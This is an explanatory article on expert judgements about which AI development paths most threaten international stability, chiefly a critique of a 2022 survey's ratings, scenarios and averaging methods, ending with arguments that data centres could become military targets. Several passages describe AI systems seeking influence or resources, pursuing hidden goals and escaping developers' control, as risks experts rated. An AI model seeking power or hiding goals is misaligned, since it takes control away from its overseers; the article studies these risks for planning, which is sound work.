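# Expert assessments of which AI development trajectories are most destabilising

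## What is being compared, and how experts are asked

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced since the early 2010s mainly through deep learning, a family of methods in which large networks of simple units learn from data. Specialists disagree about whether these methods will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, or whether new methods are needed. They also disagree about which route would endanger international stability and safety more. A development trajectory is a path AI could take, described by its technical approach, speed, arrival date and who ends up holding the capability. It is destabilising if it makes war, loss of control over AI, or the breakdown of political institutions more likely.

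Two imaginary worlds show how much trajectories can differ. In one, companies reach AGI by building ever larger data centres and training ever larger models in them. The compute (computing power) used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, and in this world the doubling continues. Few organisations can afford to take part, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. *Our latest work*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI computing, lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest AI data centre in the world and puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

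In the other world, the decisive step is finding a new algorithm. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects AGI to come from one that learns more like the human brain, and guesses that training it from scratch would take roughly one consumer gaming graphics card. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of actors worldwide could use it, and knowing the location of every giant data centre would be of little use to a government. He expects perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive results and superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. Nobody has a brain-like algorithm of this kind, and Byrnes's hardware figure rests on his views about what the brain computes. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance instead think that today's language models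 are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

### What makes up a trajectory

Scaling means improving AI by training or running deep-learning systems with more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) sorted views about how far scaling can go into three groups, for a survey that directly asked experts to compare development paths. The current-paradigm view is that today's methods can scale up to AGI. The new-paradigm view is that they cannot, and that high-level AI needs an entirely new approach, such as a different mode of learning or a fundamental insight into intelligence. The hybrid view is that current methods are on the right track but need further techniques, such as common-sense reasoning.

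The boundaries between these views are unclear, so two experts who expect the same future could choose different answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Kaplan's company, Anthropic, and its competitors train language models. Pretraining teaches the model to compress the information in text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. An expert who thinks of the current paradigm as pretraining on more and more text could consider reinforcement learning an added technique and classify today's leading models as "hybrid", while an expert who counts anything built on deep networks as the current paradigm would not.

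The political effects of scaling also depend on whether developers use the extra compute to train models or to run them, which is called inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that if extra compute goes mainly into running finished models, the first human-level systems will have less impact and there will be less need for power-intensive data centres. If developers use the extra inference inside the training process, he finds the effects harder to predict. The possible effects range from a revival of pretraining to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to produce better successors.

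Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that, because of algorithmic progress, developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, the requirement falls a thousandfold in just under four years. Byrnes expects his new algorithm to need a thousand times less compute than developers used to train language models in 2022. His scenario is unusual because the saving would come suddenly and bring far greater capability, not because of its size. The result would be a compute overhang, in which a better method could suddenly put existing computing power to much greater use. Growth in compute and algorithmic progress are also hard to separate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which would mean that a chip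 shortage slows algorithmic progress too.

Besides the technical approach, three features define a trajectory. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Kilian and colleagues offered one slow version lasting decades, two moderate ones lasting from months to just under a decade, and a fast one lasting minutes, hours or days. Their three windows for the arrival date were within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, and later. Diffusion is how widely the ability to build or use advanced AI spreads. It can be decentralised, with powerful systems freely available to citizens; multipolar, with leading companies in several countries roughly on par; or centralised in a single laboratory or government programme.

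Speed, cost and concentration can vary independently, so scaling need not be slow, expensive and concentrated, and a new paradigm need not be sudden, cheap and widespread. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which scaling brings diminishing returns, so the lead of the largest systems over modest ones shrinks and frontier capability ends up within reach of actors with little capital. There are already hints that frontier AI can be cheap. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that computers too small for anyone to monitor may soon be dangerous. Scaling can also be quick. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a takeoff of 1.5 years at full speed, driven by AI systems that do AI research. A new paradigm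 could take decades to mature, or could stay secret inside the one laboratory that found it.

A rating of one feature leaves much about a trajectory unspecified. Three paradigms, four takeoffs, three arrival windows and three kinds of diffusion combine to make 108 trajectories, 36 for each paradigm. An expert who rates the danger of "the current paradigm" with a single number is averaging over those 36, with weights that nobody sees. Suppose two experts agree that AGI from scaling would score 80 for harm if one actor held it and 20 if many did. If one expert puts the chance of concentration at three in four and the other at one in four, their average ratings will be 65 and 35. They will appear to disagree about scaling, even though their ratings differ only because they disagree about diffusion.

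The weights can also shift because the question affects when experts expect AGI to arrive. If a researcher asks an expert to suppose that today's methods suffice for AGI, she will probably picture it arriving early, with little time to prepare, because no unknown breakthrough is needed. Her rating of how destabilising that trajectory is then reflects the early date as much as the method.

Sometimes the wording of an option itself adds an assumption. One of the two moderate takeoffs in the 2022 definitions is "competitive", meaning that governments and companies pursue AI for advantage, possibly in the run-up to a conflict. Anyone who rates that option is rating both the race and the speed of takeoff. The fast takeoff likewise includes recursive self-improvement, although Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff without it.

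### What counts as destabilising

"Destabilising" covers several kinds of trouble, and a trajectory that is bad in one respect may be mild in another. One kind is a change in states' incentives, especially an incentive to strike first or to race. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe how AI could weaken that ability by helping one state track and destroy another's missiles, submarines and command systems. A state that feared this might escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. The resulting war need not involve autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

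A shift of power can also be destabilising. Between states, a sudden lead in AI could overturn the military balance, and fear of such shifts is a standard cause of war in the bargaining model, which treats fighting as a failure to reach a deal. Within a state, power could move from citizens and parliaments to a company, an agency or a small group that controls the strongest systems. Both shifts can happen while the AI does exactly what its owners want. In accidents and loss of control, by contrast, the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and in the extreme case they cannot stop it.

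Writers on AI risk long divided the causes of these harms into misuse, where somebody uses AI unethically or maliciously, and accident, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that this split covers only the last step in the causal chain. They add structural risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. Their example is the railways at the start of the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped start a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons.

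An apparent accident can also have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. The chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit at the time.

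Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, extends the idea by dividing structural risks according to where they begin. They may begin in society, as when competition pushes a company to release an untested model, or with an AI system, as when recommendation algorithms change what people believe. Society and AI may also reinforce each other, as when distrust between rival states speeds up military adoption of AI, which deepens the distrust. Kilian concedes that these categories can be hard to separate, because it is not always clear whether the social cause or the AI system came first.

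If most AI risks have structural roots, as he holds, then "structural" excludes very little, and experts may sort the same risks into different categories. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, for example, one commenter places negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replies that people do speak of "accidents" even when they assign blame, as they did with Boeing's 737 MAX. If a survey finds more worry about accidents than about misuse, that result therefore depends partly on how respondents use the words.

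### How likely, and how bad if it happened

Researchers can ask experts how likely a trajectory is, or how much harm it would cause if it happened. Kilian and colleagues asked both. For harm, they asked experts to suppose that a condition came about and then asked, "what overall impact would you expect it to have on society and security". An expert may think a trajectory very dangerous but very improbable, so anyone deciding where to spend money or attention needs both answers.

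Estimates of how likely an event is can, in principle, be checked against what later happens. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, a common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the penalty is 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. One forecast says little about a forecaster's skill, because unlikely things do happen, but the average penalty over many forecasts separates good forecasters from poor ones.

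Nobody can score the answers about harm in this way. The world will reach AGI by one path at most, so nobody will observe the damage that the other paths would have done. Even on the path taken, a war or a disaster would not show that the technical approach was to blame, because nobody can observe what would have happened with a different approach and everything else unchanged. The ratings also reflect the experts' values. An expert who rates a small war and the slow decay of a democracy on one scale must decide how much each matters, and no later event can prove that judgement wrong. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that their impact questions required substantial speculation and value judgements, a style of reasoning that they think comes more easily to policy and risk analysts than to scientists.

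Careful design can reduce the vagueness. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study that gave experts a scenario in which organisations carry on as they do now, and asked them to spread probabilities over five levels of severity in ten separate areas of harm. Readers can then at least tell whether two experts differ about physical injury or about democratic norms. But if the scenario never comes about, the answers still cannot be checked.

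### Ways of asking

Expert elicitation gathers specialists' judgements by a set procedure where direct data are lacking. Its simplest form is the one-off survey, in which researchers put the same questions to many people and tabulate the replies. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, values surveys as a record of which beliefs are common. He warns that they don't explain why people hold those beliefs, and that all the estimates could be wrong in the same way.

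A Delphi study runs over several rounds. After each round, the organisers show participants the group's answers, usually without names and often with reasons, and let them revise their own. Answers tend to converge, which may mean that participants have learned from one another or only that the outliers have given in to the majority.

Interviews are the best way to uncover experts' hidden assumptions. When an expert calls scaling dangerous, the interviewer can ask whether she means the technology, the speed or the race between states. However, interview samples are small, and the interviewer's own interests influence which topics come up.

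In a forecasting panel, participants give probabilities for precisely worded events with deadlines, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. Some panels recruit people for their forecasting record rather than their knowledge of AI. Forecasting panels are far better suited to predicting which path AI will take than to estimating how much harm the other paths would have caused.

A scenario exercise starts from several possible futures and works out what each would involve. General morphological analysis does this systematically. Analysts split a problem into dimensions, list the possible states of each, and discard combinations whose states contradict each other. Even four dimensions with four states each give 256 combinations, so the method is good for finding futures that nobody had considered, but inclusion on the list is not evidence that a future is likely.

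Simulation games put people into opposing roles, such as heads of government or of AI companies, and have them make decisions as events unfold. Play can lead to an escalation that none of the players would have predicted in a questionnaire. The results depend heavily on the players and the facilitator's skill, and even more on the rules. For example, a game whose rules assume that more compute always brings faster progress cannot test that assumption.

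## The 2022 survey that compared the paths directly

Kilian and colleagues' 2022 survey appears to be the only one in which experts compared how harmful the current, hybrid and new paradigms would be. Respondents rated the current paradigm, in which today's methods scale all the way to AGI, as by far the most harmful of the three and also the least likely.

The comparison was a small part of a larger project. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey worked at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, and wanted to build scenarios of advanced AI that leaders could use for planning. They broke the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as paradigm, takeoff, race dynamics and international governance, each with three or four possible states, called conditions. Respondents rated every condition for likelihood and impact. Kilian and colleagues posted the paper in November 2022 and revised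 it three times over the following year, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023. The abstract stresses concern about alignment failures, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and about AI that seeks influence, but does not mention the ranking of paradigms.

### Who answered

Kilian introduced an early questionnaire, *Scenario Mapping*, as research for his master's thesis. To find respondents, the team listed university groups and other organisations that study AI risk, along with AI companies that have safety teams. They looked for published machine-learning researchers and risk analysts who focus on AI. They also recruited at existential-risk conferences and on online forums about AI alignment. One forum appeal, *AI Alternative Futures*, appeared on LessWrong on 27 April 2022.

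Any reader of that appeal could take part, so the survey relied partly on respondents' own accounts of their expertise. Kilian and colleagues included two closing questions to tell specialists from enthusiasts. In a worksheet version of *AI Alternative Futures*, the possible answers ran from "very familiar" to "unfamiliar" for subjects such as AI safety and AI governance. But they published a single average for each condition, so readers cannot tell whether the specialists agreed with everyone else. They also acknowledge a strong Western bias among the respondents, which matters for a study of international stability because analysts in Beijing or Delhi might well judge an arms race or an American monopoly differently.

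Answers were anonymous, and Kilian told readers of *AI Alternative Futures* that they could skip any question. He also offered two short forms, one on likelihood and one on impact, as alternatives to the full survey. Each was supposed to take less than five minutes, which leaves under seven seconds for each of the 46 conditions. The team received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, and fewer people may have rated any one paradigm. Because the forms were separate, the people who judged scaling harmful may not be the same people who judged it unlikely.

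### The ratings

Respondents chose verbal answers, and the team converted these into averages between 0 and 1. The paradigm question gave this result:

| Paradigm | Impact rating | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Current: today's methods scale to AGI | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Hybrid: today's methods plus further techniques | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| New: an entirely different approach is needed | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Chance variation among 42 people is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.34 between the current and hybrid paradigms. Suppose individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a wide spread on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.065, and the gap is five times as large. The gap of 0.08 between hybrid and new is barely larger than one standard error, so the survey does not settle which of those two respondents feared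 more. (The calculation treats them as a random sample of experts, which they were not.)

Ratings for takeoff, arrival date and diffusion give some idea of where scaling stood among the other worries:

| Dimension | Condition | Impact rating | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Moderate, competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| | Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
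| Arrival | Within 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| | In 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| | After more than 40 years | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Diffusion | Centralised | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| | Multipolar | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| | Decentralised | 0.40 | 0.49 |

An AI arms race between states scored 0.86 for impact. AI systems that seek influence or resources scored 0.84, with a likelihood of 0.65, which Kilian and colleagues call far higher than they expected. Scaling to AGI scored 0.76 for impact, a little below these two and fast takeoff, and about level with early arrival and centralised diffusion.

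The likelihood figures are not probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues write them as percentages. The three paradigms are mutually exclusive as defined, because today's methods either suffice for AGI, need additions or need replacing. Their probabilities could therefore add up to at most 1, but the scores add up to 1.82. Those for the three arrival windows add up to 1.51. Respondents to an earlier questionnaire, *AI Alternative Futures*, were told that they could think in terms of plausibility, and a person can consistently find several rival futures plausible. Dividing each paradigm's score by the total would give 27% for the current paradigm, 40% for the hybrid and 33% for the new one. This conversion is crude, but it is a reason not to read the current paradigm's score of 0.50 as an even chance that scaling reaches AGI.

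### What the impact scale measured

The published question about overall impact doesn't specify a direction, so a large impact could be good or bad. The recruitment materials are more specific, but they conflict. In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian describes a scale from the greatest benefit for stability, security and technical safety to the greatest downside risk. Later in the post, the scale runs from "greatly increase to decrease risk". The *AI Alternative Futures* worksheet offered five answers, from "greatly increase" through "no effect" to "greatly decrease", and its instructions applied them to security. "Greatly increase" was therefore the best possible answer under the worksheet's instructions but the worst under the post's second description.

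However, few respondents seem to have reversed the scale. Fast takeoff averaged 0.88 and slow takeoff 0.20, so high numbers clearly stand for harm. If every respondent feared a fast takeoff as much as the scale allowed, anyone who reversed the scale would have given it the best possible score. Such people would make up no more than 12% of respondents, because a larger share would have pulled the average below 0.88.

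A bigger problem is how to interpret the middle of the scale. "No effect" lay halfway between the best answer and the worst. If the team spaced the five answers evenly, it would count as 0.5, so the hybrid paradigm (0.42) and the new paradigm (0.34) would both be slightly good for stability, and only scaling would be dangerous. Kilian and colleagues instead describe low scores as low impact, as if 0 meant little or no effect. The order of the three paradigms is the same either way, but saying that "scaling is about twice as destabilising as a new paradigm" makes sense only on their reading.

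*AI Alternative Futures* also told respondents who thought every condition in a group looked bad, or every condition looked good, to pick the best or worst option available, so that the answers would spread out along the scale. Anyone who followed this advice was ranking conditions within a dimension. A score of 0.76 would then mean that scaling is the worst of three paradigms, and 0.88 that fast takeoff is the worst of four takeoffs, so the two scores could not be compared.

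Many respondents seem to have followed the instruction to rank the conditions within each dimension against one another. The average score across conditions is 0.51 for paradigm, 0.55 for takeoff, and 0.57 for both arrival and diffusion, all near the middle of the scale. If respondents had rated each condition on an absolute scale of harm, there would be no particular reason for all four averages to fall there. But they do not seem to have ranked the conditions on every question. On the question about technical failures, two of the three options scored well on the harmful side, with misaligned goals at 0.70 and influence-seeking at 0.84. The comparison between scaling and fast takeoff, which belong to different dimensions, is therefore much weaker than the comparison between scaling and the other two paradigms.

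It is also unclear how many versions of the questionnaire lie behind the averages. The versions differ in more than style:

| Item | Earlier questionnaires | Worksheet | Published definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for "likely" | 60–80% | 61–90% | not given |
| Range for the lowest likelihood | 5–20% | 0–10% | not given |
| Middle arrival window | 20 to 50 years | 20 to 40 years | 20 to 50 years |
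| Third technical safety risk | explainability | inner alignment | inner alignment |

Explainability is the difficulty of working out why a system acts as it does. Inner alignment is the problem that a system may learn a hidden goal even when its developers specified the right one. An average of the two would have no clear meaning. *Scenario Mapping* asked about impact on "civilization", from "high positive" to "high negative", while the later versions asked about stability, safety and security. The published definitions also mistakenly describe arrival in more than 50 years as arrival before 2040. Kilian and colleagues do not explain which versions the 79 and 42 responses came from.

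### Scaling, or AGI that is close?

Even if respondents understood the scale perfectly, their impact ratings could reflect a fear of highly capable AI arriving early, rather than a view of the method used to build it. AGI will probably arrive sooner if today's methods suffice than if it needs something that nobody has found yet.

The scores fit this reading quite well at the ends. The current paradigm scored 0.76, close to the scores for arrival within 20 years (0.78) and AGI-level capability (0.74). The new paradigm scored 0.34, the same as arrival after more than 40 years.

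Timing alone does not easily explain the hybrid paradigm's rating, however. Suppose respondents judged each paradigm only by when they expected AGI to arrive under it, using the ratings for the three arrival windows. They would reach 0.76 for the current paradigm if they saw about a 90% chance of arrival within 20 years and otherwise expected it in 20 to 40. To reach 0.34 for the new paradigm, they would have to be certain that AGI was more than 40 years away. They could reach 0.42 for the hybrid by giving about a two-thirds chance to more than 40 years and the rest to 20 to 40. But that fits poorly with the likelihood ratings, in which the hybrid was the most plausible paradigm and 20 to 40 years the most plausible window. Something besides timing probably lowered the ratings of the hybrid and new paradigms, perhaps the instruction to rank from best to worst or a belief that new techniques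 would make AI safer.

Respondents rated the hybrid close to the new paradigm, even though it still uses deep networks. This counts against the idea that they feared deep learning as such. If they had worried that deep networks are opaque or hard to control, they should have rated the hybrid close to the current paradigm. The hybrid and the new paradigm both require some further development before AGI, which may explain their similar scores. Respondents could also have had technical reasons, because a hybrid system with added common-sense reasoning might cause fewer accidents. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

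The wording of the options changed between versions. In the earlier *AI Alternative Futures* questionnaire, respondents rated "Deep learning (current paradigm)", which reads like the name of a method. The worksheet *AI Alternative Futures* instead lists "Current paradigm is capable to scale to high-level systems", a statement about how far that method can go. One person may have rated the effects of deep learning, while another rated the effects of finding out that AGI needs no further breakthrough. A follow-up survey could separate the two by fixing the arrival date and level of capability and varying only the technical approach.

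### The puzzle of the compute overhang

The survey also asked what might suddenly accelerate AI. Respondents gave a compute overhang an impact rating of 0.71, and a new insight or architecture only 0.30. At first sight this supports the fear of scaling, because respondents seemed much more worried about large amounts of computing power than about new ideas.

The published definitions undermine that reading. Kilian and colleagues define an overhang as when "a new algorithm, overlooked insight, or paradigm" makes far better use of existing computing resources, and capability rises rapidly as a result. They define innovation as a new insight, machine-learning paradigm or architecture that accelerates capabilities. These are nearly the same event, and a new paradigm could cause either. If anything, the definition of innovation is more dramatic, since it describes capabilities going "from 0 to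 100".

The two ratings are compatible. An overhang involves existing hardware, so its effects could spread quickly, whereas turning an insight into a working system might take years. Respondents might also have hoped that a better understanding of intelligence would help people control AI. But then the danger comes from a sudden gain on existing machines, which a new method, such as Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, can also produce.

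A simpler explanation is that people responded to the labels. Both the *AI Alternative Futures* worksheet and the earlier questionnaire listed "Compute overhang or bottleneck" as a single option, and neither mentioned algorithms beside it. An overhang is spare computing power and a bottleneck is a shortage, so the option combined near opposites. Readers of AI-risk forums would have known "overhang" from arguments about sudden takeoff, while "new insight" sounds like ordinary scientific progress. If people did respond to the labels, the 0.71 mostly reflects a fear of sudden jumps, which the fast takeoff rating had already captured, and it adds little to the case against scaling.

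### From single ratings to whole futures

To build scenarios, Kilian and colleagues had to combine ratings of single conditions into ratings of whole futures. They used general morphological analysis, a method the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed for problems with many dimensions that are hard to measure.

A configuration describes a complete future by combining one condition from every dimension. Four of the 14 dimensions have four conditions and the other ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations. That makes 46 conditions in total, and the published definitions and the worksheet both list 46. Kilian and colleagues give the number as 47 in most places and 42 in a few, but the miscount does not affect any of the ratings.

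No one can read 15 million scenarios, so the analysts next carry out a cross-consistency assessment. They list all the conditions along both sides of a grid and strike out pairs that cannot occur together. Each deletion also removes every scenario that contains the pair. For example, an analyst might judge that a slow takeoff, which lasts decades, is incompatible with AGI arriving within 20 years. Striking out that pair would remove one scenario in twelve, or 1,259,712 in total. After enough deletions, a manageable set of coherent scenarios remains.

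In a typical study, a small group of specialists goes through the pairs of conditions together. Kilian wrote in a forum comment that the method does not usually use elicitation, and using survey ratings was one of his project's novelties. But respondents rated each condition separately and software made the pairs, so nobody gave an opinion on scaling combined with centralised diffusion or with open access. The ratings therefore cannot show whether scaling would be dangerous in itself or only in some of the 36 combinations of takeoff, arrival and diffusion that could accompany it.

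The consistency check also seems to have removed very little. Kilian and colleagues report 1,120 pairs after it, but 46 conditions can form only 1,035. The most likely explanation is that the team added the survey's three speculative items about superintelligence. Counting these as a fifteenth dimension gives 49 conditions and 1,119 pairs across different dimensions, one fewer than reported. If so, the check removed only pairs within the same dimension, such as fast takeoff with slow takeoff. It would have kept plainly contradictory combinations, such as AI that stays about as capable as it was in 2022 and a fast takeoff to superintelligence.

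#### Why the average of two likelihoods misleads

For each pair, the team averaged the two impact ratings and the two likelihood ratings. Their own worked example pairs AGI-level capability (impact 0.74, likelihood 0.51) with a competitive takeoff (0.50 and 0.55). The average impact is 0.62, which they give as 0.6, and the average likelihood is

(0.51 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.53.

The average of 0.53 cannot be the chance that both AGI and a competitive takeoff happen, because that chance can be no higher than the 0.51 chance of AGI alone. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. Without assuming anything about how they are related, it could be anywhere from 0.06, the smallest possible overlap given these probabilities, to 0.51.

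The error grows as a scenario gains detail. Four conditions that often appear together in stories about dangerous AI are the current paradigm (0.50), fast takeoff (0.45), arrival within 20 years (0.42) and centralised diffusion (0.38). Their average likelihood is 0.44. If the figures were probabilities and the conditions were independent, the chance of all four would be under 0.04. The conditions probably make one another more likely, so the true figure would be higher, but it could not exceed 0.38. Adding influence-seeking AI (0.65) raises the average to 0.48, although adding a condition can never make a scenario more probable.

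Averaging produces an equally odd result for impact. Fast takeoff scored 0.88 and centralised diffusion 0.75, so together they score 0.815. The method therefore rates a fast takeoff inside a single secretive laboratory as less harmful than a fast takeoff where control is unspecified. Kilian and colleagues argue in their introduction that the potential for disaster is greatest where dangers from AI agents and changes in the political environment meet. An average of separate ratings cannot express that idea, because it does not account for one danger making another worse.

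#### The four scenarios

The team next plotted the pairs by impact and likelihood and sorted them into four groups with k-means clustering. The user of this algorithm chooses the number of groups, and each group starts with a centre. The algorithm assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It uses only the scores, not the meaning of the conditions, so two conditions can land in the same cluster because respondents found them equally worrying, even if neither makes the other more likely. The researchers then matched conditions to the clusters and wrote a story for each.

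"Balancing Act" is the mildest of the four. Countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic, large AI companies lose their dominance, and small groups of innovators find a new paradigm that takes more than 40 years to mature. Cyber-attacks are the main danger. In "Accelerating Change", several leading companies take 20 to 40 years to develop AI, and power moves from states to corporations too fast for institutions to cope. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", which uses the hybrid paradigm, general intelligence emerges from many limited systems that communicate with one another. The worry is that no one controls the network as a whole.

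The "Emergence" scenario is built on scaling and has the highest impact. The current paradigm keeps producing jumps in capability until a compute overhang sets off a radical gain. This happens before 2042 in a non-Western country, during an arms race. Advanced AI is too expensive for most actors, so it stays inside major companies or secret government programmes. Some of the companies work with the military or are taken over by the state. The technical dangers are system failures, hidden goals and power-seeking. Kilian and colleagues judge the scenario somewhat unlikely but with very severe consequences.

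"Emergence" turns the experts' existing ratings into a story without adding new judgements, so it is not a second piece of evidence against scaling. The current paradigm, the overhang, the arms race, fast takeoff and centralised diffusion all had impact ratings above 0.70, and the procedure groups conditions with similar scores. The story's decisive jump depends on the overhang, which by the published definition can come from a new algorithm or paradigm. If it did, scaling would come first and a new method afterwards, and readers could not tell from the survey which had caused the damage.

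### What the correlations rest on

Kilian and colleagues also found almost perfect correlations between some dimensions, including 0.994 between the main class of risk and the main technical risk, and 0.993 between arrival date and type of developer. They suggest that such relationships show how a change in one part of the AI system could influence another, and that they might serve as a basis for warning indicators. But because the data are people's opinions, the correlations don't show that one change would cause another. The same respondents could worry about both early arrival and private developers even if early arrival would not change who develops AI.

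A more basic problem is that the team averaged the conditions within each dimension to get a single score. The takeoff score therefore mixes fast, moderate and slow takeoffs. A person who dreads a fast takeoff and welcomes a slow one can get the same score as someone who thinks speed makes no difference. The averaged scores largely reflect a habit of choosing high or low answers, which would make almost any two dimensions positively correlated.

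The number of data points behind the correlations is also uncertain. Kilian and colleagues averaged the responses in bins of ten for one of their scatterplots, but they do not specify whether they calculated the correlations from the same bins. Some averaging is likely, because raw answers on a five-point scale would hardly ever correlate at 0.99. If they did use the bins, the 42 impact responses would give about four points. With four points drawn from two unrelated, normally distributed quantities, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one in five will exceed 0.6, the team's threshold for drawing a link in their network of dimensions. Fourteen dimensions form 91 pairs, so chance alone would produce about 18 links. Chance would rarely produce several correlations above 0.99, but shared answering habits could.

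The analysis of single conditions looks more relevant to scaling. A community-detection algorithm, which looks for tightly linked clusters in a network, divided the conditions into two groups. One contained the current paradigm, fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance, early arrival and centralised diffusion. The other contained the hybrid and new paradigms, cooperation, strong governance, late arrival, and multipolar and decentralised diffusion. This could suggest that experts see scaling as part of a dangerous combination of conditions.

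The division also follows the impact ratings, though. Of the conditions whose ratings appear above, the nine in the current paradigm's camp range from 0.88 for fast takeoff to 0.60 for uncontrolled moderate takeoff, while the six in the other camp range from 0.56 for multipolar diffusion to 0.30 for a new insight. Sorting these conditions by how harmful respondents thought they were would have produced the same two camps. Readers cannot tell from the network whether respondents believed that scaling would bring about an arms race or merely thought both were harmful.

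### Exploration and prediction

While the survey was still running, Kilian called it "rather ambiguous" in comments on the forum. He said that it was his first attempt at a survey and that such a project was hard to complete in six months. In *AI Alternative Futures* he warned that the impact section "can be especially vague and hard to judge". The paper attributes the lower number of responses on impact, 42 compared with 79 on likelihood, to the difficulty of those questions.

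His main defence is that the exercise was meant to explore possible futures, not to predict one. Kilian and colleagues say the same in the paper, calling forecasts of specific trajectories untenable. They wanted to show planners neglected combinations, and rough ratings may be good enough for that. A planner who had thought only about cyber-attacks and autonomous weapons could learn something from "Shadow Intelligent Networks" even if its likelihood score is meaningless. The averaging error also does less harm here, provided nobody uses the scores to decide which future should get the most money.

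The defence does not cover every use the authors make of the numbers. They conclude from the likelihood ratings that belief in a fast takeoff and in a single controlling laboratory has declined since earlier surveys. That claim about expert opinion requires comparable questions and a known group of respondents. The claim that experts consider scaling the most destabilising path requires at least as much. The survey supports a narrower claim, that in 2022 a few dozen self-selected and mostly Western respondents, many of them probably already concerned about AI risk, thought society and security would be worse off if existing methods led to AGI than if AGI needed something more.

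## Whether scaling makes rivalry between states more dangerous

Respondents to the 2022 survey rated both an arms race between states and centralised diffusion as very harmful, but nobody asked them whether scaling would cause either. Some writers on strategy think scaling makes war more likely, because it needs huge data centres that only a few firms and states can afford and that rivals can see and bomb. Others think these data centres make scaling easier to control than other paths, because inspectors can count them.

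### Why data centres could become targets

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes arguments that both camps use. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its score on standard benchmarks, and points out that leading AI companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country with more chips has in effect a larger workforce. Few companies can make the chips, and Taiwan is central to their production. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

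Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that only rich states with their own AI companies and data centres could build superintelligence first. They think the United States is best placed and China might be able to compete. This concentration need not cause a war, and foreign-policy experts disagree about whether it is dangerous at all. Much depends on how much of an advantage a lead would give. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine". Its adherents expect that once AI automates AI research, even a small lead will become one that nobody can close. In this view, the leader could then develop weapons and defences that make an enemy's nuclear forces useless.

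A nuclear-armed state that expected this would have a reason to act before its rival gained the lead. As precedents, Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Scaling gives a worried state something to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible measures:

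- spying on a rival's developers
- secretly degrading training runs or stealing model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
- openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply with malware
- bombing or shelling the site
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

No above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles, they argue, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

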